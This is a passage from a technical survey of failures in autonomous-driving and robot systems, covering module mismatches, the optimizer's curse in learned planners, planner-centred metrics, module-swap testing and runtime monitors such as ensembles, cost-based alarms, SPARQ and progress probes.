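|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect forecasts | 0 | 12 | 0.746 | 2 | 0.881 |
| Wayformer | 0.87 | 14 | 0.654 | 6 | 0.837 |
| MTR | 0.94 | 12 | 0.697 | 8 | 0.818 |
| MTR-Mini | 0.98 | 16 | 0.697 | 2 | 0.850 |
| Autobot | 1.07 | 14 | 0.585 | 8 | 0.790 |
| Simple extension of current motion | 1.52 to 2.93 | 18 | 0.697 | 4 | 0.748 |

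The planner that keeps several futures did better than the single-future planner with every predictor. However, it also did better with perfect forecasts, which contain only one future, so discarded futures cannot be the whole cause. Wayformer, the most accurate learned predictor, did not give the best driving with either planner. Autobot's forecasts changed most from one moment to the next, which may be why it scored so badly with the single-future planner. Each collision adds two percentage points to the collision rate, so the smaller differences in that rate come from one or two runs.

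### Inputs worse than the planner was tuned for

Suppose engineers tune a planner on exact positions, and it passes parked cars with 0.5 metres to spare. They then connect it to a detector whose sideways error has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres. The car touches the parked car whenever the error exceeds 0.5 metres in the wrong direction, which happens in about 4.8% of passes, or one in 21, even though neither module has a fault that its own test would reveal. A margin of one metre would cut this to about one in 2,300, but the planner would then reject many gaps that the car could have used.

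Prediction modules face a similar mismatch. The car's own path is fixed in a recording, but in use the module's forecasts affect what the car does, and therefore what nearby drivers do, which the module then has to forecast. Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, call this the dynamics gap. They tested eight predictors with two planners in a simulator with reactive traffic. Forecast error on recorded data had no significant correlation with driving performance, but error measured while the car was driving correlated strongly with it.

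They estimate that the dynamics gap accounts for 77% of the discrepancy with one planner and 70% with the other. The same method attributes 70% of the discrepancy with the first planner to considering several futures instead of one. The first planner's two figures total more than 100%, so the causes must overlap.

A late forecast can also do more harm than a rough one. With the simulator running in real time, a rule that assumes constant speed took about a millisecond and gave a driving performance of 0.753. HiVT, a neural network, took 24 milliseconds and gave 0.616. When the simulator ran thirty times slower, HiVT's figure rose to 0.753, almost level with the simple rule's 0.761. A test on recordings would miss this effect because it pauses the recording until the forecast is ready.

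### The plan whose cost is most underestimated

When a planner chooses the cheapest of many plans, part of the cost often comes from a learned model, which may forecast other road users or the machine's own motion. The predicted cost of plan i is

ĉᵢ = cᵢ + εᵢ

where cᵢ is the real cost and εᵢ is the model's error. Some plans look cheap because they are good, and others only because their error happens to be negative. The planner therefore picks underestimated plans more often than others. The errors may average zero over all the plans and still be well below zero for the chosen one. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which deals with the same bias in randomised experiments, credits Smith and Winkler (2006) with introducing it as the optimizer's curse.

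If a planner scores 100 equally good plans with independent, normally distributed errors of standard deviation σ, it picks the plan with the most favourable error. On average, that plan looks about 2.5σ better than it is. The figure is 1.5σ for 10 plans and 3.2σ for 1,000. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) approximates it as σ√(2 log N) for N plans, which gives 3.0σ for 100 plans and is a little high. For PDM-Closed's 15 proposals, the figure would be 1.7σ if their errors were independent. But the proposals all rely on the same forecasts, so their errors are partly shared. An error that is the same for every plan does not affect the choice, so the effect is smaller than 1.7σ.

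If all the plans are equally good, picking the one with the lowest predicted cost does no harm, although a safety check based on that prediction becomes too lenient. The choice does harm when the model is less accurate for some plans than for others. Suppose a familiar plan has a real cost of 10, which the model predicts exactly, and 99 unfamiliar plans each have a real cost of 12, which the model predicts with errors that have a standard deviation of 1. Each unfamiliar plan has only a 2.3% chance of getting a lower predicted cost than the familiar one, but the chance that at least one of them does is about 90%, so the planner will usually pick a plan that is two units worse.

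*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) shows this effect in simulated robots whose planners use world models, which are learned models that predict what the robot will see after a series of actions. In each round, the planner samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost and samples new ones around them. On a task with a door between two rooms, the success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 rounds and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. Faulty position labels in the training data contributed to these failures.

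The effect is common but not universal. Tian and colleagues tested thirteen combinations of model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%. The predicted cost was about as low for the bad plans as for the good ones, so it didn't help to identify the bad ones.

A control experiment in *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) separates the effect of the search from that of the learned score. Searching harder with a learned score lowered the true result on all tasks but one, while searching harder with a perfect score maintained or improved it on all but one. However, a learned score does not always harm stronger optimisers more. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared planners that follow gradients with planners that sample,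 and found all of them over-optimistic by nearly the same amount. Much of that over-optimism came from how their shared value estimate was trained.

A planner can also fail because it never tried a good plan. To tell this apart from choosing badly among the plans it tried, Jia and colleagues take a sequence of actions known to solve the task and compute its cost with the planner's own model. If the known solution has a lower cost than every plan the planner tried, the search missed it. Otherwise, the model gave a bad plan a cost no higher than the known solution's. In a task where a robot pushes a T-shaped block, the search was at fault in 29 of 34 failures with one model. In the Metaworld robot-arm tasks, the search was never at fault.

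The right repair depends on which module is at fault. A search four times larger improved the real outcome only where the search had been at fault. The robot solved 127 of 168 new Metaworld tasks when it ignored the model and followed the average of similar recorded demonstrations, but at most 87 when it used the model to choose among the demonstrations.

A plan can be unsafe even when the model is accurate, if the cost function leaves out a hazard. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) therefore separates underestimated costs from omitted ones. For example, better forecasts would not help a planner avoid wet paint if its cost function has no term for it.

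### Scoring a module by its effect on the plan

Developers usually rank detectors by how many objects they find and how accurately they place them. These scores give task-relevant failures much the same weight as harmless errors. Philion and colleagues proposed a planner-centred metric instead, the planning KL-divergence (PKL). They trained a neural planner to return a probability for each place the car might be over the next four seconds or so. They then ran it twice, once with the true objects and once with the detector's, and compared the results:

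PKL = Σ D_KL( p(x | true objects) ‖ p(x | detected objects) )

Here x is the car's position at one future moment, and the sum runs over these moments. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the second distribution differs from the first, so a perfect detector scores zero.

When the researchers deleted five vehicles from each scene, the standard nuScenes score hardly depended on which five, but the PKL score was worse when the missing vehicles were close or fast. The researchers also asked people which of two sets of detection errors was more dangerous in 75 scenes where the two metrics disagreed, and 79% of the 730 responses agreed with PKL's ranking. Some participants' comments suggested that they had misunderstood the task, and agreement with intuition is weaker evidence than better driving.

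Ivanovic and Pavone (2021), in *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation*, objected that a bad PKL score may be caused by the planner inside the metric, since a better planner might have planned well with the same detections. They instead learned a cost function from human driving, calculated how sharply the cost changes when a predicted position changes, and gave more weight to errors where it changes more.

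In one of their examples, two forecasts of an approaching vehicle are equally far from the truth, but one veers into the car's path and the other veers away. The sensitivity is 0.90 for the first forecast, 0.21 for the second and 0.57 for the true future. Their formula multiplies the error by 1 + max(0, sensitivity − 0.57), so the first forecast's error grows by a third and the second's does not change. (The paper gives the difference as 25%, which is correct as a share of the larger figure.) Farid, Veer and colleagues later used the same distinction to build a runtime monitor in *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles*.

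Planner-centred metrics are better than plain accuracy for deciding which detection errors to fix first, but they do not show how well the car will drive. Tran and colleagues point out that the metrics are still open-loop, so they miss how the car's behaviour affects other drivers. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023), which proposes another metric of this kind, adds that scores are comparable only when they come from the same planner.

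The planner's open-loop score can mislead in the same way. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) adjusted the plans of UniAD, an end-to-end model, by a few centimetres. The plans moved slightly further from the human path, yet the closed-loop score rose by 9.5 points.

### Replacing one module at a time

To find the faulty module, a tester has to change one module and leave the rest alone:

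1. Choose a fixed set of closed-loop scenarios that includes the failures. Run the complete system on them several times to see how much the results vary by chance.
2. Freeze every module, including its weights, parameters and software version.
3. Replace one module with another that accepts the same inputs and returns the same kind of output. This can be an independent design or, in a simulator, a perfect module that returns the true positions or the true futures.
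4. Rerun the same scenarios and compare them one by one. Count new failures as well as those that disappear.
5. Put the original back and repeat the test with the next module. Then replace two modules together.

If a crash reliably disappears with a different planner, the frozen perception was good enough to drive on, and the original planner was at fault. If the crash remains, the tester has learned little, because the new planner may have the same weakness. The tester can then learn more by substituting a perfect module. If the car still crashes when given the true positions, better detection alone would not have prevented the crash.

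Some crashes disappear when either module is replaced. Suppose a detector places a parked car 0.4 metres too far to the side, and the planner leaves a margin of 0.3 metres. Either a perfect detector or a planner with a margin of 0.6 metres would prevent the crash. The test shows which repairs work, but it cannot always identify a single faulty module.

The last step matters because modules interact. Bouzidi and colleagues tested a predictor that extends each road user's current motion. It tied for the best score among the imperfect predictors when paired with one planner and came last when paired with the other. A tester who tried only one planner would have drawn the wrong general conclusion about that predictor.

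When a tester replaces the planner but keeps the same perception network, the network's outputs still change. The new planner takes the car to different places, where the cameras record different images and the detector makes different errors. A crash may disappear just because the car arrived a second later, so the tester should repeat the runs before blaming the old planner.

### Sixteen textbook planners on UniAD's perception

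Look applied this kind of replacement to UniAD, which crashes in about two thirds of the scenarios in the HUGSIM simulator. UniAD has learned modules for tracking, mapping, motion forecasting and predicting which areas other vehicles will occupy. Its learned planner takes the internal features of these modules as input, and a final optimiser pushes the planned path away from areas likely to be occupied. The modules also produce results that a person or another program can read, such as a list of vehicles with forecasts and a mask of the drivable area. Look fed these results to his own planners, which had no detailed map and sent six waypoints to the same controller that UniAD's planner uses.

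Each of his sixteen planners combines one of four ways to find a path with one of four ways to turn it into a trajectory. Among the path methods, the reference line follows the road and ignores obstacles, and A* searches a grid for the best-scoring path. Hybrid A* considers only paths a car can follow, and RRT* grows a tree of random samples. Among the trajectory methods, the lattice compares many sampled curves, and optimisation adjusts the controls step by step. The speed search keeps the path fixed and chooses only the speed, and the dynamic window compares simple arcs the car can reach within half a second.

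HUGSIM adds cars to recorded streets. In the 436 scenarios, these cars stand still, drive ahead of the test car, approach it, cross its path or steer straight at it. The driving score, from 0 to 100, is the share of the route completed multiplied by an average for safety and comfort. UniAD's own planner scored 32.0.

| Path | Lattice | Optimisation | Speed search | Dynamic window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
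| Reference line | 34.9 | 35.6 | 29.5 | 31.5 |
| A* | 35.9 | 33.8 | 26.2 | 35.7 |
| Hybrid A* | 35.1 | 41.8 | 30.7 | 33.9 |
| RRT* | 30.7 | 41.0 | 31.2 | 28.0 |

Six of the nine gains over UniAD's planner and two of the seven losses were larger than two standard errors. The best planner, hybrid A* with optimisation, gained 9.7 points, with a standard error of 1.4. The highest of sixteen noisy scores is likely to be too high, but only by about 2.5 points if all sixteen planners were equally good. RRT* with optimisation also gained 9.0 points, so luck is an unlikely explanation. Look did not tune the planners on HUGSIM.

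The best planner gained most with standing cars (18.8 points) and oncoming cars (17.8 points). UniAD's planner hit the standing car in 31 of 80 scenarios, and the textbook planner in 13. The best planner gained nothing against cars that steered at the test car. Both planners depended on UniAD's forecasts, which did not predict such attacks. The textbook planner also left the route more often in turns, because UniAD's road mask often lacked the branch the planner needed to take.

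The textbook planner starts more slowly, but caution does not explain the whole gain. Its advantage was 14.6 points in scenarios where the two planners drove at nearly the same speed, and only 4.0 points where the textbook planner was much slower. The scoring may have helped it, since HUGSIM does not penalise driving in the oncoming lane, which is one way to pass a stopped car. The scenarios are also variants of a limited set of scenes, so the standard errors understate the real uncertainty.

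The planners' ranking on exact inputs did not hold when they used UniAD's perception. With true positions and a detailed map in nuPlan, a lattice planner that followed the route scored 90.0, while hybrid A* with optimisation scored 81.6. With UniAD's perception, the corresponding lattice planner was almost seven points behind. This is consistent with some planners tolerating perception errors better than others, although the two simulators also differ in scenarios and scoring.

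UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. The best textbook planner completed the route in 31 of these, or 17%, and Look attributes those 31 crashes to UniAD's planner. The other 151 crashes were not necessarily caused by perception. In 131 of them, the textbook planner also hit a car, which could mean that the detections were bad, that both planners were bad, or that no planner could have avoided a crash. In the remaining 20, it neither completed the route nor hit a car, so it must have failed in some other way, such as leaving the route. One of the other fifteen planners might have completed some of the 151.

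Look did not run the planners on the simulator's true positions, which could have divided these crashes further. UniAD's planner may not be able to accept true positions, but the textbook planner could, and any crash it then avoided would be evidence of errors in UniAD's perception or forecasts. The 31 runs are therefore a minimum for the planner's share on this evidence, subject to chance variation between runs, and they do not measure perception's share.

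### Joint training and the loss of inspection points

Supporters of end-to-end learning argue that developers create many of these losses by building modules separately. With joint training, a detector learns to avoid the mistakes that spoil plans. The modules exchange long lists of numbers instead of labelled boxes, so some information about the sofa can reach the planner even without a class label. The planner also trains on the imperfect inputs it will receive in use. Selection can still be a problem, because many end-to-end models generate several trajectories and choose among them with a learned score.

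Joint training can bring these improvements but does not guarantee them. UniAD is an end-to-end model, yet hand-written planners used its outputs better than its own planner did. Other end-to-end models vary widely. For the same 436 scenarios, Look lists scores of 44.9 for WA-JEPA, which is ahead of his best planner, and 16.1 for VAD. WA-JEPA has its own perception, so its lead could come from joint training, better perception or something else.

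Defenders of modular systems mainly reply that joint training can also remove the points where engineers inspect errors. Look could replace UniAD's planner only because UniAD's modules return readable results. If a network returns only a trajectory, a tester has nowhere to connect another planner or insert the true positions. Bouzidi and colleagues say modular systems remain popular because they are easier to interpret, validate for safety and develop.

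A jointly trained model can keep readable outputs, as UniAD does, but its planner may not use them. UniAD's planner reads internal features, so a correct box around a vehicle does not prove that the planner took the vehicle into account. Alpamayo-1.5 had the same problem when its plan ran into an obstacle that its features revealed. Before relying on a readable output, an engineer should change it, for example by deleting a vehicle, and check that the plan changes too. In UniAD, this means changing the features behind the box, which is much harder than editing a list of objects.

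## What a runtime monitor can watch

Testers who replace modules one at a time can explain a crash afterwards. A runtime monitor has to give a warning while the car is driving, without the true positions and future movements that a simulator supplies. The argument for installing a monitor depends on assumptions that developers can test on their own system.

### Premises a developer can test

The argument assumes that nobody can list every shift beforehand. For example, the programmers of Fail2Drive's rule-based expert did not foresee the vending machine that it later hit. A developer can test this assumption by comparing this year's failures with the hazards that engineers listed last year. The assumption fails in closed settings, such as a shuttle on a single private route, and for the many shifts that are easy to name. A rain sensor detects rain, and the car's position shows whether it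 has left the mapped area. For these shifts, a direct check needs fewer resources than a learned monitor and is easier to trust.

The argument also assumes that a component rarely reports its own failure. Learned planners can extrapolate confidently, and their confidence may not drop before a crash. In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) collected 50 crashes of a driving model and found that the likelihood the model had assigned to its plan four seconds earlier gave no usable warning. Hand-written planners are often an exception. PDM-Closed brakes hard when even its best proposal would soon lead to a collision, and it could pass that result to a monitor. A network can also encode information about obstacles without using it to avoid them. Alpamayo-1.5's internal features revealed obstacles that its trajectories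 ran into. Some monitors read such features directly.

The third assumption is that there is time to act between a bad output and the harm. At 15 m/s, a warning four seconds before impact leaves 60 metres. A car can stop well within that distance on dry tarmac, but on packed snow it needs nearly all of it, which leaves almost no time to react. The time is too short when a pedestrian steps out from behind a van ten metres ahead, or when a car comes round a snowy bend too fast. When a robot arm spills coffee beans, the harm is done by the time anyone can see the error.

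A monitor must also fail in different situations from the component it checks. If engineers build both from the same recordings, both may have the same gaps.

### Distance from the training images

An input monitor measures how far the current input lies from the training data. It compares images by their feature vectors instead of their pixels, because two photographs of the same street can differ in almost every pixel. A network computes each image's feature vector f, a list of roughly 500 to 1,500 numbers describing the content.

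Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, took these vectors from vision foundation models, large image networks whose developers trained them on diverse data so that they could serve many purposes. The simplest score in the study is the average similarity to the n training images,

c(x) = (1/n) · Σᵢ cos(f, fᵢ)

where fᵢ is the feature vector of training image i, and the cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way. To save time, the monitor can compare f with the mean training vector alone, so that the cost no longer grows with n. But if half the training images show daylight and half show night, their mean may resemble neither.

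A density model keeps such groups apart. A Gaussian mixture describes the training vectors as several overlapping clusters. A normalising flow instead learns an invertible function g that turns the training vectors into a standard normal distribution, which gives

log p(f) = log N(g(f); 0, I) + log |det J|

Here N is the standard normal density, and J contains the derivatives of g at f, which correct for how much g stretches or squeezes the space. A low log p(f) means the image is unlike the training images.

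Keser and colleagues fitted these models to Cityscapes, a set of street images. They set each threshold so that 95% of new Cityscapes images passed as familiar. The table gives the share of unfamiliar images that also passed, so lower is better. The foundation model is Grounding DINO. Entropy measures how uncertain an image-labelling network's output is, and GradNorm uses the same network's gradients.

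| Unfamiliar images | Foundation model with flow (%) | Same architecture, ordinary training, with flow (%) | GradNorm (%) | Entropy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real obstacles on the road | 16 | 44 | 43 | 88 |
| Objects edited into street images | 2 | 53 | 94 | 86 |
| Dense artificial fog | 0 | 35 | 6 | 90 |
| Artificial rain | 2 | 5 | 0 | 86 |

The entropy column supports the claim that a network's own uncertainty rarely reveals when it is failing. The labelling network's uncertainty missed nearly nine in ten of the clearly unusual images. The density model also matters. When similarity to the mean vector replaced the flow, the same foundation model missed 52% of the real obstacles and 82% of the edited ones.

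Small changes are harder to detect. The best combination failed to flag 36% of images with light artificial fog and 35% of images taken in real rain, compared with 8% in real fog, 4% in snow and 2% at night. The artificial rain imitates drops on the lens, which are apparently easier to detect than a wet street. The results for edited objects may also be inflated, since the monitor could be reacting to traces of the editing. Keser and colleagues tried many networks and chose which ones to report by their scores on these same test images, which biases the reported scores upward.

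The main weakness of monitoring for unfamiliar images is that the system won't necessarily misread them. Keser and colleagues tested this on images of Indian streets, using a labelling network trained on Cityscapes. Its accuracy, measured by how well its labelled areas overlapped the true ones, was 43.6% on all the images. It was 46.9% on the half that the familiarity score ranked most similar to Cityscapes, and 49.4% on the most similar quarter. An operator would have to reject three quarters of the images to gain 5.8 points. The score is only weakly related to accuracy, and it is a poor guide to which images the network will get wrong.

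An input monitor still has practical advantages. It needs no examples of failure and no access to the component it protects, so a carmaker can add it to a detector bought from a supplier. But it must run a large network on every image. In the example of the coned-off lane, it would probably raise an alarm because of the cones, which did no harm, rather than the white line that stopped the car.

### Disagreement between models

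Separately trained networks tend to disagree where they had little data, and Filos and colleagues used this in robust imitative planning. The method is now six years old but remains a clear example of the idea. They trained several copies of an imitation planner, each on a different resampling of the recordings and from different starting weights. Copy k gives a plan y in scene x a score log qₖ(y | x), which is higher the more the plan resembles what the expert would do. The alarm signal is the variance of these scores,

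u(y) = Varₖ [log qₖ(y | x)]

The copies can also help to choose the plan. An ordinary ensemble picks the plan with the best average score. Robust planning picks the plan whose lowest score is highest:

y* = arg max_y minₖ log qₖ(y | x)

In driving, both versions add a term that rewards plans for ending near the goal. Suppose three copies score two plans that end at the same place:

| Plan | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Average | Worst | Variance |
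|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | −1 | −9 | −3.67 | −9 | 14.2 |
| B | −4 | −4 | −5 | −4.33 | −5 | 0.2 |

A scores higher on average, but B scores higher in the worst case. Two copies give A a likelihood typical of expert driving, while copy 3 gives it one about 3,000 times (e⁸) lower. If copy 3 is right, A could be a swerve into a wall. No copy gives B a high likelihood, but none gives it an extremely low one. The variance between copies depends on the plan as well as the scene, so an alarm with a variance threshold of 5 would sound if the car were about to follow A, but not B.

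Filos and colleagues trained their planners in one CARLA town and tested them on road shapes that the town lacked. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the car reached its destination without an infraction.

| Planner | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional imitation learning, one network | 65.7 | 60.0 | 20.0 |
| Imitative model, one network | 74.3 | 70.0 | 20.0 |
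| Ensemble, best score | 68.6 | 75.0 | 6.0 |
| Ensemble, average score | 84.3 | 97.5 | 38.0 |
| Ensemble, worst score | 87.1 | 87.5 | 42.0 |

Scoring each plan by its average or worst rating across the ensemble worked better than using a single network, but the results do not show which of the two is better. The worst rating led the average by about three points on turns and four on roundabouts and trailed it by ten on hills, with standard errors of 6 to 14 points. Scoring by the best rating from any ensemble member did worse than using a single network on roundabouts. Even the best ensemble failed on more than half of the roundabout runs, so careful scoring did not make up for missing training data.

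The variance worked better as an alarm than a single network's confidence did. Filos and colleagues reported that it was high enough four seconds before the ensemble's crashes to serve as a detector. They also had the planner request help from the simulator's autopilot when the variance was high, and its success rate on the hardest tasks rose as it learned from the answers. But 50 crashes per planner in one simulator are weak evidence that the alarm would work on real roads.

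The computation grows with the number of copies. That was acceptable for the small networks of 2020, but Alpamayo-1.5 has 10 billion parameters, and running five copies of it ten times a second would need a very large computer in the car. Some later monitors for robot arms therefore estimate uncertainty from a single policy, the learned program that chooses the arm's movements. *Progress Probes P^2* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested one of these, FIPER, which combines the novelty of the image with the policy's uncertainty over its next actions. The action-uncertainty half of FIPER had an AUROC of 0.79 in simulation and 0.57 on a real arm. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen failing moment gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing would score 0.5.

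Disagreement cannot reveal a mistake that all the copies share. If every copy has learned that a moving car keeps moving, they may all give a score of −1 to a plan that drives into a stationary van. The variance is then zero, and the worst score equals the average. Adding more copies trained on the same recordings would not help, because the shortcut is in the recordings.

### Forecasts that make the plan worse

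Monitors that watch inputs or disagreement don't check whether an error matters to the plan. Farid and colleagues built a monitor that does this for the prediction module. If the module predicts that a car will stay in the next lane, the monitor should raise an alarm when that car cuts in, but not when it turns off into a side street.

To do this, it compares costs instead of positions. The module returns M possible futures for each road user, and the planner computes a cost for each, which rises with the risk of collision. The monitor sorts these predicted costs from lowest to highest, as ĉ₁ to ĉ_M. When the predicted moment arrives, it computes the cost c* of what actually happened and raises an alarm if

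c* ≥ ĉ_{M−n}

With 20 futures and n = 1, the alarm triggers when the actual cost reaches the second-highest predicted cost. If that is 8, an actual cost of 12 after a cut-in triggers the alarm, but a cost of 1 after the car has turned away does not. The planner has already computed the predicted costs, so the check takes less than 0.1 milliseconds.

For the test, people reviewed 2,568 short stretches of simulated driving in nuPlan and marked the 3.5% in which a wrong forecast had put the car at risk. The table compares the methods, each at its most favourable threshold.

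| Monitor | What triggers the alarm | AUROC | False alarms (%) | Misses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farid and colleagues | Actual cost near the top of the predicted costs | 0.946 | 8.4 | 7.9 |
| Partial cost degradation test | Statistical test for rising costs | 0.932 | 18.5 | 5.8 |
| Uniform cost degradation test | Statistical test for rising costs | 0.912 | 10.6 | 11.5 |
| Time to collision | Time to collision falls below a limit | 0.864 | 17.3 | 13.7 |
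| Reachability | The other road user could force a collision | 0.862 | 23.7 | 7.2 |
| Likelihood | The road user did something improbable | 0.693 | 45.9 | 24.5 |

The three monitors that use the planner's costs rank highest. The likelihood monitor, which measures only how surprising the behaviour was, ranks far below the others. People often do improbable things in traffic, and most of them are harmless. On recordings of human drivers that contain no collisions, the likelihood monitor raised an alarm in 58.5% of stretches, compared with about 6% for the cost-based monitors.

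Because harmful errors are rare, most alarms from even the best monitor are false. It caught 83 of about 90 harmful stretches but also raised about 208 alarms in the other 2,478, so roughly five alarms in seven were false. The thresholds were chosen on the same data used for scoring. A version whose threshold was set in advance by a formula was meant to miss at most 5% but missed 13.9%.

This monitor responds to surprises, so it raises no alarm when the module correctly predicts a dangerous situation and the planner drives into it anyway. It also cannot raise an alarm before the other car has started to deviate. Its most important limitation is that it computes the actual cost from perception output, so the cost leaves out any pedestrian the detector has missed.

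### Objects that perception missed

*System-Level Safety Monitoring and Recovery for Perception Failures in Autonomous Vehicles* (Chakraborty, Feng and colleagues, 2024) addresses this gap with a monitor called SPARQ, a neural network that rates the plan as safe, risky or critical. Its inputs are the scene as the planner received it, the planned trajectory, and the estimated position and speed of an object that the detector may have missed.

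The SPARQ network was trained on Las Vegas scenes from the nuPlan recordings. In a typical example, one road user was deleted and a planner worked on the incomplete scene. The road user was then put back, and the resulting plans were scored with a ranked list of rules. Avoiding a collision comes first, followed by staying on the road, obeying traffic lights and keeping to the speed limit. From these examples, the network learned to estimate the scores in milliseconds, faster than the full calculation. It rates about 256 plans in 24 milliseconds, so it can also look for a safer alternative when the current plan is critical.

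On other scenes from the same city, SPARQ had a false-positive rate of 8.1% and a false-negative rate of 8.5%. Chakraborty and colleagues compared it with three reachability methods, which compute where the missed road user could go or whether the two vehicles could collide. Those methods caught 92% to 99% of critical plans, but only 23% to 35% of the plans they flagged were critical. SPARQ caught 92% of critical plans, and 72% of the plans it flagged were critical. A car that stopped whenever a reachability method flagged its plan would often stop when the missed object was unlikely to cause danger.

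Part of SPARQ's lead comes from how the researchers set up the comparison. They computed the correct ratings with one model of how vehicles move, and SPARQ learned from ratings of the same kind. The reachability methods used a different model, so they missed some critical plans even though they are conservative.

The larger limitation is that SPARQ doesn't find the missed object. Another monitor has to detect that something is missing and estimate where it is, for example by comparing camera and laser readings. In the experiments, the researchers supplied the object's true position and speed, so the published error rates assume that this first monitor works perfectly. If it detected 70% of missed objects, the combined system could catch at most 64% of the critical plans they cause (0.70 × 0.92). Chakraborty and colleagues leave robustness to new places and driving habits for future work,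 so it is not yet known how SPARQ performs under these shifts, where it would be most useful.

Even when the detector had missed nothing, SPARQ flagged 96% of the planner's plans that would have broken a safety rule.

### Erratic actions and stalled progress

Some failures show only over time. A robot arm may hesitate between two ways of grasping a box, or carry on smoothly long after dropping it. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) presents Sentinel, a monitor with one part for erratic behaviour and another for lack of progress. Neither needs recordings of failures.

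The part for erratic behaviour, STAC, uses the fact that many robot policies plan a block of several actions, carry out the first few and then plan again. Consecutive blocks overlap, so the policy plans the actions for some moments twice. STAC measures the distance between the two versions,

s = D(pₜ(a), pₜ₊ₖ(a))

where a stands for the actions in the overlap, pₜ and pₜ₊ₖ are the policy's distributions over them at the earlier and later planning times, and D is a statistical distance. A large s means that the policy has changed its plan abruptly. The part for progress gives images to a vision-language model, a network that can answer questions about pictures, to judge whether the task is moving forward.

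A policy can fail while its plans stay consistent. When Bhardwaj and colleagues tested STAC alone on six simulated tasks, its AUROC for detecting failing moments was 0.44, slightly worse than guessing, and it did no better on a real robot arm. Their policy apparently planned consistently even when it failed. This result is evidence against using consistency as the only signal, but not against Sentinel as a whole, because Sentinel's second part is meant to catch failures in which the plans stay consistent.

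Bhardwaj and colleagues propose a much cheaper measure of progress, which they call a progress probe. They worked with π0.5, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. In a successful demonstration that lasts T steps, they label step t with the share of time remaining,

ζₜ = 1 − t/T

and fit a linear function of the model's internal activations z to predict it: ζ̂ = w·z + b. During use, the monitor compares this estimate with the share that should remain at that time, given the average length μ of a successful run:

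s = ζ̂ − (1 − t/μ)

Suppose a successful run takes 20 seconds on average. After 15 seconds, a quarter of the task should remain. If the arm is still trying to pick up the knife and the probe estimates that 70% remains, then s = 0.70 − 0.25 = 0.45, and the monitor raises an alarm if its threshold is below 0.45. An arm that works faster than usual gets a negative score and triggers no alarm.

The probe adds only 0.026 milliseconds because it uses activations the model already computes. Robometer, a 4-billion-parameter model that estimates progress from images, takes 550 milliseconds. The simulated test used 600 runs, half of which were failures.

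| Monitor | Needs examples of failure | AUROC, whole runs | AUROC, single moments | Time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | No | 0.909 | 0.788 | 0.026 |
| FAIL-Detect, on activations | No | 0.904 | 0.888 | 0.17 |
| SAFE, simple network | Yes | 0.930 | 0.894 | 0.12 |
| Robometer, retrained | Yes | 0.922 | 0.830 | 550 |
| STAC | No | 0.477 | 0.442 | 0.40 |

The probe is close to the best monitors on whole runs but further behind on single moments, perhaps partly because its score s depends on elapsed time. Failed runs continue until the time limit, and once a run has lasted longer than average, 1 − t/μ is negative and s keeps rising. A simple timer might therefore separate many failed runs from successful ones, but none of the baselines was a timer. The probe's clearest advantage was on tasks left out of its training, where its result for whole runs was still 0.900, while FAIL-Detect's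 fell to 0.634.

The warnings also came late. With the threshold set to give false alarms in 5% of successful runs, a quarter of the way through the run the probe had caught none of the failures. It had caught 19% by halfway, 54% by three quarters and 64% by the end. That may be soon enough to stop an arm that is fumbling with a knife. A car falling behind schedule at a blocked road also has time, but a car about to hit something doesn't.

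On a real arm, the probe scored between 0.66 and 0.92 on five tasks and 0.26 on the sixth, pouring coffee beans into a bowl. When beans spill, the arm keeps making the right movements and the image hardly changes, so progress appears normal. A probe trained without that task scored 0.84 on it. All these scores are rough because each task had only 20 runs. Bhardwaj and colleagues report an average of 0.78 for the probe, the highest of all the monitors, but the plain mean of its six task scores is 0.72. The plain mean for FAIL-Detect is 0.76, so the real-arm results do not establish that the probe is the most accurate monitor.

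### Stated reasoning against the trajectory

Newer driving models write out their reasoning before they return a trajectory, so a monitor can also check whether the two agree. If the model writes that it will stop but returns a trajectory that continues at full speed, at least one of the two is wrong. Cercola and colleagues found this kind of mismatch in Alpamayo-1.5.

Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, collected 150 pairs of text and trajectory from Alpamayo-1.5 in simulated scenes built from real drives. In a third of the pairs, the text was not a sound description of what the car should do. Most of these unreliable texts described something that was not there, such as a vehicle ahead that was in the next lane. 40 of the 52 texts about following a vehicle were reliable, but only 16 of the 42 about changing lanes were. In 26 of the 100 pairs with reliable texts, the trajectory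 did not carry out the stated manoeuvre.

Checking the text against the trajectory is difficult because the road may bend. In one scene, the text described a nudge to the left to avoid a rubbish bin. The car moved from 0.96 metres right of the lane centre to 0.54 metres left of it, as described. But because the road bent to the right, the trajectory ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's original heading, which appears to contradict the text.

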